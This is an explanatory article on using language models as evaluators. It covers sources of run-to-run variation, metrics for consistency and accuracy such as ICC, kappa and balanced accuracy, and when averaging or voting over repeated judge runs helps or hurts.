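# Consistency and accuracy in language models used as evaluators

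## How language-model judges work and how the two goals are measured

A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to score, compare or flag text, usually text that another model produced. Researchers use judges to rank models on public benchmarks, companies use them to check what their chatbots tell customers, and AI laboratories use their verdicts as a reward signal in training. Judges are appealing mainly because they cost less than human graders, who are also slow. A team that changes its chatbot every week would need human graders every week.

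A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it receives the same input again under the same settings. It is accurate if its verdict matches a human label or a verified answer. Neither guarantees the other. A judge that returned "pass" for everything would be perfectly consistent but wrong about every answer that should fail. A judge with high accuracy over a thousand answers may still change its verdict on one of them from one hour to the next.

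### One answer, from judge prompt to stored score

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support chatbot to return headphones bought 40 days ago. The chatbot replies only that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. To find out whether that was a good reply, a program pastes both messages into a judge prompt, the full set of instructions the judge receives.

The most important part of the judge prompt is usually the rubric, the written criteria that define what each score or label means. Here, the rubric might give a 5 to replies that state the policy correctly and offer a useful next step, a 3 to replies that only state the policy correctly, and a 1 to replies that get the policy wrong. The prompt may also contain a reference answer, in this case a good reply from the support team that mentions the headphones' two-year warranty. Some prompts add a few graded examples, and many ask the judge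 to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. The prompt ends with the output format, such as the word "Score" and a whole number from 1 to 5 on the last line of the judge's response.

The judge writes a short paragraph saying that the reply gets the policy right but leaves out the warranty, then gives a score of 3. A second program, the parser, reads the score from the last line and stores it in a database with the reply's ID. If the shop has set a pass mark of 4, the reply fails. Nobody is likely to read the paragraph again, since the dashboards and release decisions all use the score.

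Even routine steps, such as parsing the judge's output, can distort the result. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The parser recovered all ten verdicts for only 180 answers. The 30 failures all came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions lost every answer. A team that drops such answers without saying so ends up testing its judge on a different set from the one it chose.

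The shop used pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates one output at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two replies to the same message and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows ties. Pairwise comparison suits a shop choosing between two chatbots, but it cannot show whether either is good enough to serve customers. A yes-or-no flag, such as whether a reply misstates the refund policy, is pointwise scoring with two labels, and Zhu's checklist scores are the sum of ten such flags.

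### Why the same input can produce different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a plain account of the mechanism. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the raw scores into probabilities, and hands them to a decoder that picks one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the pick. With raw scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

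$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A judge about to write its number on the last line might assign raw scores of 2 to "3", 1 to "4" and 0 to "2", with all other tokens negligible. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a third of runs would store something other than a 3. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "3" rises to 87%. The judge's score distribution is the set of probabilities over the possible scores before the decoder picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and users request it by setting the temperature to 0.

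A chain of thought complicates this, because the score distribution depends on the text before it. If one run opens with the missing warranty and another opens with the correct policy, the score probabilities will quite possibly differ. Hydari and Iqbal describe the same effect in support agents, where one sampled token can lead to a different action, such as a clarifying question in one run and an escalation in another.

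Setting the temperature to 0 generally doesn't make a hosted model's output repeatable, because the server's load varies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post on the open-source serving program SGLang, explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. The order can change the result because computers keep only a limited number of digits. A forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from that point. In a blog entry, the software developer Simon Willison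 (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which named the varying load as the primary reason that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic.

LMSYS ran a single prompt 50 times at different batch sizes and got three or four distinct outputs from the open model Qwen3-8B. A harder test with prompts of varying length produced as many as 18. A deterministic mode reduced this to one output in every test but slowed the model by about 34% on average. A team that runs its own judge can therefore get repeatable outputs if it can tolerate slower ones, but a team that uses a provider's model mostly has to accept whatever repeatability the provider offers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, outputs differed about a quarter of the time for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for the open model llama3.1-8b.

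A judge can word its reasoning five different ways and still reach the same verdict, such as a score of 3, each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on token probabilities. It found that shorter outputs are less affected because they contain fewer tokens that could change, and that tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 contribute little to the variation. This suggests that, other things being equal, a judge that outputs only a label should be more consistent at temperature 0 than one that reasons first.

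Providers have removed the temperature setting from a growing number of models. In a catalogue of 205 models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 with no temperature control, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Another 25 accept no seed, the number that would make random draws repeatable. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud support neither a temperature setting nor access to token probabilities, so users can't read the score distribution directly. And according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's thinking is always on, so a judge that runs on it reasons before its verdict whether or not the prompt asks it to.

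The resulting noise can be large. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between groups of people, one hosted model returned a different score on roughly two thirds of repeated identical calls. By comparing repeat rates with those of a model with adjustable temperature, the study estimated that hosted decoding behaved as if the temperature were between 0.5 and 0.9. Unlike the two-thirds figure, this estimate assumes that different model families respond to temperature in similar ways, which nobody could check directly.

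### Runs, order, wording and version

If the shop's judge returns a 3 ten times out of ten, it is consistent in the strict sense. The shop still doesn't know what would happen if an engineer rephrased the judge prompt, if the provider updated the model, or, in a pairwise comparison, if the two replies swapped places. People call all of these "consistency", which causes a good deal of confusion. It is safer to call them wording consistency, version consistency and order consistency, and to keep plain "consistency" for repeated runs.

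*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies two long-established terms from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is stability when the same test is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is stability across versions of a test that are supposed to be equivalent, which for a judge means equivalent prompts. Repeating the same call ten times measures only test-retest reliability.

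In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on language models as raters of learners' English, Kishore (2026) argues that a paraphrased prompt that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Kishore advises fixing the rubric first, then varying only what should be irrelevant (the order of the score descriptions, the role the prompt assigns to the judge, the output format), and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting any data.

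The effect of reply order should be measured separately because a judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be strongly biased by order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, notes that a judge that always picks the first reply would have a perfect test-retest score and the largest possible position bias. The paper defines position bias as the distance between the first reply's win rate and 50%, measured over pairs shown in both orders. It also reports a position flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the replies swap places.

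A flip rate over repeated runs measures run noise, provided the order of the replies stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave the judge each question 50 times and randomized the order of the two replies on each trial, so its flip counts include order effects as well as run noise.

Version consistency is the hardest to test from outside. Norman and colleagues note that hosted models drift when providers update them, sometimes without notice. A team that rescores last month's answers and gets different results can't tell whether an update or ordinary run-to-run noise caused the change unless it already knows how large that noise is. Lin recommends recording the provider, model, version, query date and temperature, and archiving the exact prompts and raw outputs, which at least makes it possible to determine the cause later.

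### Measuring consistency

The table shows made-up scores from one judge that rated four support replies five times each, with the same judge prompt and settings throughout.

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 20% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 20% |

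The flip rate is the share of runs on one item that depart from that item's most common verdict. With $N$ runs, of which $n_{\max}$ gave the most common verdict,

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{N}.$$

The average flip rate here is 20%. The rate can be at most 50% with two possible verdicts and 67% with three (first reply, second reply or tie). It is easy to explain and works for labels as well as scores, but it treats a change from 3 to 2 the same as a change from 5 to 1.

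Krippendorff's alpha does take size into account. It compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement one would see if the scores had landed on items at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same reply, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. For the four replies, $D_o = 0.35$ and $D_e = 4.48$, so alpha is 0.92. Most people would call that excellent, even though the judge departs from its usual score one time in five. Alpha is high because every departure is by a single point, while the replies range from very good to very bad.

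The intraclass correlation splits the variance of the scores into a part that belongs to the replies, $\sigma^2_p$, and a part that belongs to the runs, $\sigma^2_r$:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_r}.$$

The variance within a row averages 0.175, which estimates $\sigma^2_r$. The four row means have a variance of 2.65, of which 0.175/5 = 0.035 is run noise that remains after averaging five runs, so $\sigma^2_p$ is 2.615 and the ICC is 0.94. Yagubyan uses ICC(2,1), one of several versions of the ICC, which treats every run as a separate rater and also penalizes the judge if one run's scores are higher overall than another's. On these scores, ICC(2,1) is also 0.94.

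If the shop stores the average of $k$ runs instead of a single score, the run noise shrinks by a factor of $k$ and the dependability coefficient becomes

$$\Phi_k = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_r/k}.$$

With $k=1$ this is the ICC, and with $k=5$ it is 0.99. However, $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of the judge's own long-run average scores, so if the judge overrates polite replies on every run, that error is counted in the numerator and makes the judge look more dependable. Statistics computed from reruns alone cannot detect this repeatable error, the part of a judge's error that recurs on every run.

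Alpha, the ICC and dependability also depend on how much the items differ. Suppose the shop improves its chatbot until the replies are all fairly good, and $\sigma^2_p$ falls to 0.175. The ICC drops from 0.94 to 0.50, and the coefficient for the five-run average is only 0.83, although the judge has not changed. Zhu found the same effect with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistent the yes/no items of a checklist are with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so an error-free judge would have scored almost the same. In Zhu's simulations, with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Reports of a reliability coefficient should therefore include the spread of the items, since thresholds such as "above 0.7 is acceptable" mean little without it.

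Kishore extends the dependability coefficient to several prompts and several models. Write $q$ for prompts, $m$ for models and $r$ for runs, with $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ for how many of each the team averages over. The error then has a relative part, made of everything that changes the order of the replies,

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_q n_m n_r},$$

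and an additional part, made of everything that shifts all the scores up or down together,

$$\frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m}.$$

The dependability coefficient counts both parts as error. The generalizability coefficient counts only $\sigma^2(\delta)$ as error and suits cases where only the order of the replies matters.

Kishore applies this to simulated ratings of 120 written requests by three models, with four prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. Across runs, every pairing of one prompt with one model had an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But when prompts and models also counted as sources of error, a single call had a generalizability of 0.74 and a dependability of 0.67. Five runs of one pairing raised these only to 0.78 and 0.71, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised them to 0.88 and 0.84. Extra runs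 helped less because $n_r$, the number of runs, divides only the run term in the formula. Kishore chose the variances for illustration, so the relative sizes of these errors in real judges have to be measured. A team that always uses the same panel of models may also treat the panel as fixed, which raises the coefficients but limits the conclusions to that panel.

### Measuring accuracy

The measures described so far don't need labels, but measuring accuracy does, and the result is only as reliable as the labels. In Kishore's simulated data, a single human rater had a reliability of 0.69 and the average of three raters had a reliability of 0.87, which limits how closely any judge can agree with those ratings.

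For pairwise comparisons, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the reply that humans preferred. The result depends on how ties are counted. Suppose humans compared 100 pairs and called 30 of them ties, and the judge, which never returns a tie, matches them on 60 of the other 70. Leaving out the human ties gives an accuracy of 86%. Treating a tie as a label like any other gives 60%, and giving the judge half credit for each tie gives 75%. Norman and colleagues leave out human ties, and many published figures are calculated the same way. Pairwise accuracies from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how each study counted ties.

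Pass/fail verdicts raise a different problem, because two judges can agree with humans equally often even when one is more useful. Suppose humans passed 90 of 100 support replies and failed 10. One judge passes all 100. A more useful judge passes 81 of the 90 good replies and fails 9 of the 10 bad ones. Both agree with the humans on 90 replies.

| Measure | Judge that always returns "pass" | Judge that is right on 90% of each class |
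|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

With "pass" as the positive class, sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. Balanced accuracy is their average. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rescales balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

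Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement $p_o$ and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The humans pass 90% of replies and the first judge passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Raw agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The more useful judge passes 82 replies (81 good and 1 bad), so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. Its kappa is 0.144/0.244 = 0.59.

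Which of these should a team use to choose a judge? Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy, and their argument starts from what many teams do next, which is to compare two chatbots by their pass rates. If the true pass rate is $x$, the judge reports

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x),$$

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is sensitivity and FPR (the false-positive rate) is 1 minus specificity. A true difference of $\Delta x$ between two chatbots therefore shows up as $\Delta y = J\,\Delta x$. With the more useful judge from the table, chatbots that deserve pass rates of 90% and 80% get 82% and 74%. The order survives and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. With the always-"pass" judge the gap vanishes.

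In one case from practice, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher raw accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In 100,000 simulated contests, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of contests, compared with 67.5% when selecting by raw accuracy. However, the simulation drew each judge's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so it included many judges that no team would consider.

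The derivation also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both chatbots. If it is more lenient towards one chatbot's style, the reported gap can be wrong in size and even in direction, which is why Collot and colleagues want responses from several models in the labelled set. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting bad replies and rejecting good ones, though many shops would not. Zhu recommends reporting the two error rates separately and for each checklist item, which gives a team results it can act on. In that study, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

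Norman and colleagues want kappa as the headline number, ahead of raw agreement. Collot and colleagues object that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known, and that kappa changes with the mix of labels. Kappa does depend on the mix, since the more useful judge above, with the same 90% on each class, would have a kappa of 0.80 on an evenly split set. Collot and colleagues' case seems stronger for verified answers. When the "truth" is another person's opinion, kappa is still useful because a team can use it to check whether the judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other on the same items.

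The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also come from something other than chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with human preferences, Norman and colleagues compare 85% raw agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the gap to chance. But with three equally common labels, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage excludes pairs that humans called ties. If their kappa includes those pairs, as the three-way labels suggest, ties account for much of the difference.

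For scores on a scale, the common measures are correlation with human scores and mean error. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Mean error is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. Because positive and negative errors cancel out, teams often also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign.

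A judge can do well on all of these measures and still have a serious fault. Kishore built a bias toward length into the simulated data. The judge's averaged ratings correlated at 0.88 with the human mean, and the mean difference was 0.01 standard deviations. But for each standard deviation of extra length, the judge's ratings rose 0.23 points more than the human ratings did. The reliability and agreement statistics did not reveal this bias, which appeared only when Kishore regressed the errors on length. The same check works for any feature that a team has reason to suspect.

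### Ranking tasks and pass marks

A judge's severity is its tendency to score everything lower than a reference does. Suppose humans give four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judge ranks the replies in the same order as the humans, so its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell better outputs from worse ones regardless of the absolute level of the scores, is perfect on these replies. But each of its scores is one point below the humans' score, and at a pass mark of 4 it fails one of the two replies that should pass.

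| Measure | What happens if the judge scores every reply one point lower |
|---|---|
| Flip rate, alpha and ICC over repeated runs | Nothing: the lower score comes back on every run |
| Pairwise accuracy | Nothing |
| Correlation with human scores | Nothing |
| Generalizability coefficient | Nothing |
| Dependability over several prompts or models | Falls if only some of them score lower |
| Mean error | Moves by exactly one point |
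| Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa on the scores | Usually fall, if the judge was on target before |
| Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed pass mark | Sensitivity falls or stays put, specificity rises or stays put |

A shop that wants to know which of two chatbots is better has a ranking task, so the judge's severity doesn't matter as long as the same judge scores both chatbots. Pairwise accuracy and correlation are the right measures for this task, while kappa on the raw scores could lead the shop to reject the judge that ranks best. A shop that blocks every reply scoring below 4 has a pass mark, and it needs to know the judge's error rates at that mark, because a judge with a correlation of 1.0 could still reject half the good replies. Severity also matters in comparisons over time. If the judge prompt changed between March and April, a difference in severity between the two prompts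 looks just like a change in the chatbot.

Constant severity is easy to correct. In the example, lowering the judge's pass mark from 4 to 3 corrects every decision. Collot and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's J on labelled data kept separate from the data used to test the judge. Changing the threshold does not help a judge that ranks the replies in the wrong order.

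$\Phi(\lambda)$, a variant of the dependability coefficient that includes the pass mark, is a ratio of squared distances from that mark. Much of its value depends on how many answers are close to the mark, so it can't be read as the share of correct decisions, even though both lie between 0 and 1. Zhu compared the two at four pass marks. The judge made the correct decision on 90% to 96% of answers, while the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. On perfectly correct verdicts, the index reached only 0.54 to 0.68. Teams therefore need to label some answers to measure how often a judge's pass or fail decisions are correct.

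## When theory says the two goals conflict

Variation between runs is part of a judge's total error, so a change that makes a judge more consistent often makes it more accurate too. The two goals conflict only when the same change increases another part of the error.

### Three parts of a judge's error

Write the score that a judge gives reply $i$ on run $r$ as

$$x_{ir} = t_i + b + d_i + e_{ir}.$$

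Here $t_i$ is the score the reply deserves. The offset $b$ is the same for every reply, and a severe judge has a negative one. The item-specific error $d_i$ differs from reply to reply but comes back every time the judge scores reply $i$. The run noise $e_{ir}$ changes on every run. Across replies $d_i$ averages zero, and across runs so does $e_{ir}$. If a team stores the average of $k$ independent runs, the mean squared error is

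$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \sigma^2_d + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{k}.$$

Only the last term contains $k$, so averaging reduces only run noise. Suppose one judge scores every reply exactly 8 points too low on a 100-point scale. Its mean squared error is 64, no matter how many runs are averaged. A second judge scores 2 points too low on average, and its run noise has a standard deviation of 6. Its mean squared error is 4 + 36 = 40 on a single run and 4 + 36/9 = 8 for the average of nine. The first judge is perfectly consistent but has the larger error even on a single run.

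In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives a two-part version of this equation, bias squared plus noise squared, and calls it trivial but extremely important. *How noisy is your company*, a book review in strategy+business, has human examples of a three-part version: judges who give harsher sentences for bank robbery than their colleagues do, underwriters who disagree about the price of one policy, and a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The first two are differences between people, which become one judge's fixed errors, $b$ and $d_i$, once a team has settled on that judge.

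Subtracting one score from another shows which parts matter for which task. To rank replies A and B, a team looks at

$$x_A - x_B = (t_A - t_B) + (d_A - d_B) + (e_A - e_B),$$

from which the offset has disappeared. To measure consistency, the team compares two runs on the same reply:

$$x_{i1} - x_{i2} = e_{i1} - e_{i2}.$$

The item-specific error also drops out here, so no number of repeated runs can reveal it. Suppose A deserves a 4 and B a 3, and the judge has an offset of −1. With no other error, it gives them 3 and 2, which is the right order. If it also overrates B by two points because of B's polite tone, it gives them 3 and 4. The order is then wrong on every run, so the flip rate is zero.

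Repeatable errors can even help keep a reliability coefficient up. In the checklist data from Zhu, independent errors at the judge's own rates would have lowered KR-20 from 0.523 to about 0.470. The judge's actual errors clustered within questions and answers, and the coefficient stayed at 0.522. Similarly, in the simulation by Kishore, the variance attributed to real differences between the replies is 1.09 for the models and 0.87 for the human raters. Part of the excess is the models' bias toward length, which the analysis treats as signal.

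Finding $d_i$ requires human labels, and one label per reply is barely enough because the rater's error on that reply is included in the same term. With several raters per reply, a team can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the human raters.

A judge's severity cancels out when two of its own scores are compared, but not when a score is compared with a fixed pass mark. A severe judge can therefore fail good replies even if it ranks all replies perfectly. This is easy to miss when judges are assessed by their correlation with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that the severity of 12 judges of Brazilian exam essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, while their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

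Even for rankings, an offset is only harmless among outputs that share it. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, and proved this point with a short construction. Take the scores $x_{ti}$ of the responses to task $t$, with average $\bar{x}_t$, and pick any target average $m_t$. The new scores

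$$x'_{ti} = a_t x_{ti} + (m_t - a_t\bar{x}_t), \qquad a_t > 0,$$

keep every ranking within the task and have exactly the average $m_t$. So a judge could order all the replies to each customer correctly and still make the chatbot look better at refunds than at deliveries when the opposite is true. (A scale with only nine points restricts the possible rescalings, though it doesn't rule them out.) The same problem arises between two versions of a chatbot if the judge is more lenient towards one of them, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that testing on more tasks does not remove the resulting error.

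### How inconsistency limits correlation with the truth

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard formula for this limit in 1904. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, defines the reliability of a set of scores as the share of their variance that does not come from measurement error. If the judge's scores have reliability $r_{xx}$ and the labels have reliability $r_{yy}$, the correlation that a team observes is

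$$r_{xy} = R_{xy}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

where $R_{xy}$ is the correlation without measurement error on either side. Since $R_{xy}$ is at most 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root, apart from sampling error.

If a judge has an ICC of 0.50 over repeated runs, its single scores can correlate with perfect labels at 0.71 at most. Averaging five runs raises the reliability to 0.83 and this cap to 0.91. Against one human rater with a reliability of 0.69, the caps are 0.59 for single scores and 0.76 for the five-run average. The cap depends on both the judge and the set of replies, because a narrower spread of replies lowers the reliability of an unchanged judge, as Zhu showed for reliability coefficients in general.

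Unreliable human labels sometimes limit a judge's measured accuracy more than the judge's own inconsistency does. Lyu and Thompson estimate a reliability of only 0.093 for workers' average ratings by occupation. Even a judge that reproduced the workers' underlying opinions perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.30 with those averages, which is the square root of their reliability. A low correlation with human scores is therefore weak evidence against a judge until someone has checked how well the humans agree.

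Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate $R_{xy}$. If $r_{xx}$ comes from repeated runs, the result is the correlation the judge would reach after averaging endless runs, and item-specific error keeps it below 1. This estimate does not measure the offset, and it can make the judge look more accurate than it is. The averaged panel in Kishore's simulation correlates with the human mean at 0.88, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.87}$ gives 0.98, even though the panel overrates long requests. Longer requests also tended to be better, so the bias mostly pushed scores in the right direction. Schumacker adds that a corrected value above 1 means the errors were not random, and that the correction does not improve the scores themselves, so a shop that blocks replies still has to use the noisy ones.

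High consistency raises the cap on a judge's accuracy but doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always answers "4" has a flip rate of zero. If humans give four replies 5, 4, 4 and 3, its mean error is also zero, and it matches the humans exactly on half of them. But it cannot tell the best reply from the worst, and its correlation with the human scores is undefined because its own scores have a standard deviation of zero. One judge that Lyu and Thompson examined, based on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, came close to this. It gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had rated differently. It was right on 63% of those, but its accuracy across all the pairs, with half credit for ties, was 50.7%.

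Consistency is thus necessary for a high correlation but far from sufficient. Only the score that the team stores needs to be consistent, since a judge whose single runs vary a lot can still produce an excellent average.

### When the variation carries information

Suppose the judge gives answer A a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. A is the better answer.

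With greedy decoding, the judge gives both answers a 4 on every run, so its scores are perfectly consistent but don't distinguish the answers. With sampling, both get a 4 in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs, and A scores higher in the other 64%. The long-run averages are 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. If each answer's scores are averaged over five runs, the averages tie only when all ten scores are 4s, which happens 0.6% of the time.

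| Method | Repeatability | A ranked above B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Same scores on every run | 0% (always a tie) |
| One sampled score each | 40% of scores depart from the usual one | 64% |
| Most common of three sampled scores | 35% depart | 58% |
| Average of five sampled scores | Averages vary, with a standard deviation of 0.22 | 99.4% |

Taking the most common of several scores moves the judge back toward the tie that greedy decoding produces, because the most common score for both answers is 4. Averaging also uses the less common scores, which voting discards. If the provider reveals the score distribution, a team can compute the averages, 4.4 and 3.6, without sampling.

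The example works because the less probable scores favor the better answer. If B were the better answer, sampling would rank the pair wrongly 64% of the time, while greedy decoding would return a harmless tie. Whether a judge's less probable scores carry information about quality is an empirical question, and the section on fixed output and averaged scores covers the experiments.

A lower temperature can also exchange one kind of inconsistency for another. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how with two equally good wordings of a judge prompt. One wording leans toward candidate A by a gap of $a$ in raw scores and the other leans toward B by the same amount. Disagreement between two runs with the same wording is

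$$U_{\text{call}} = \frac{1}{2\cosh^2(a/2T)},$$

and the part of the variation that comes from the choice of wording is

$$U_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh^2(a/2T).$$

When the wordings are split evenly between the two candidates, disagreement between runs with the same wording and disagreement due to wording always add up to one half. With $a = 1$ and a temperature of 1, each wording picks its favoured candidate 73% of the time, and two runs with the same wording disagree 39% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, they disagree only 1.3% of the time, but the verdict depends almost entirely on which wording the team chose. If the wordings all lean the same way, lowering the temperature makes both kinds of disagreement disappear. In a test with 48 wordings, Feng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to 0 nearly eliminated disagreement between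 repeated calls, while the wording component rose almost fivefold.

### Why voting helps on some items and hurts on others

The usual argument for repeated runs on pass/fail verdicts is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

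Suppose a judge is right about one reply with probability $q$ on each run. The majority of three runs is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = q + q(1-q)(2q-1).$$

The last term is the gain from voting, and it is negative when $q$ is below one half. For example, voting raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 78.4% on one reply but lowers it from 40% to 35.2% on another. Voting makes the verdict more repeatable on both replies, even though it makes the judge less accurate on the second. The chance that two independent verdicts agree rises from 58% to 66% on the first reply and from 52% to 54% on the second.

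The effect of voting on a whole set of replies depends on how the judge's errors are spread across them, as well as on its average accuracy. If a judge is right 70% of the time on every reply, three votes raise its accuracy to 78.4%. If it is always right on half the replies and right 40% of the time on the rest, its average is also 70%, but three votes lower it to 67.6%, and more votes would push it toward 50%. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves that accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. In one of the paper's examples, a judge is right 80% of the time on three fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy starts at 60%, peaks at about 63% with five votes, and then falls back toward 60%. It rises at first because accuracy on the easy items quickly approaches 100%, then falls because accuracy on the hard items, which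 starts closer to 50%, takes longer to approach zero. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports similar rises and falls in real models and attributes them to the mix of easy and difficult queries.

Condorcet's theorem is sound, but one of its premises fails here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between its two premises. Voters who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are independent only if one holds that evidence fixed. But in some cases the fixed evidence is misleading, and voters are then wrong more often than right. Repeated runs of one judge are an extreme case because they share the model, the prompt and the reply. The runs can be independent for a given reply, since each draws fresh random numbers, but nothing guarantees that $q$ is above one half for that reply.

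Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to rankings. They had two open models score their own solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Let $p$ be the probability that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a right one. Then

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p),$$

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. At $p = 0.6$, for instance, the parts are 0.36 and 0.24. If averaging more runs pushes $p$ to 1, the variance disappears and the error grows to 1, so the judge is now consistently wrong about that pair. In their experiments, variance generally fell as they spent more on scoring, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. That range depends on the extrapolation,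 though the plateau itself appeared within the budgets they tested.

### Noise on one reply and noise in an average

How much run noise matters depends on what the team reports. Suppose the shop scores 400 replies once each to estimate its chatbot's average quality. The replies differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1, and the run noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is

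$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 0.5^2}{400}} = 0.056.$$

A judge with no run noise would give a standard error of 0.050. If the shop makes another 400 calls, rerunning the judge on the same replies would lower the standard error to 0.053, while scoring 400 new replies would lower it to 0.040.

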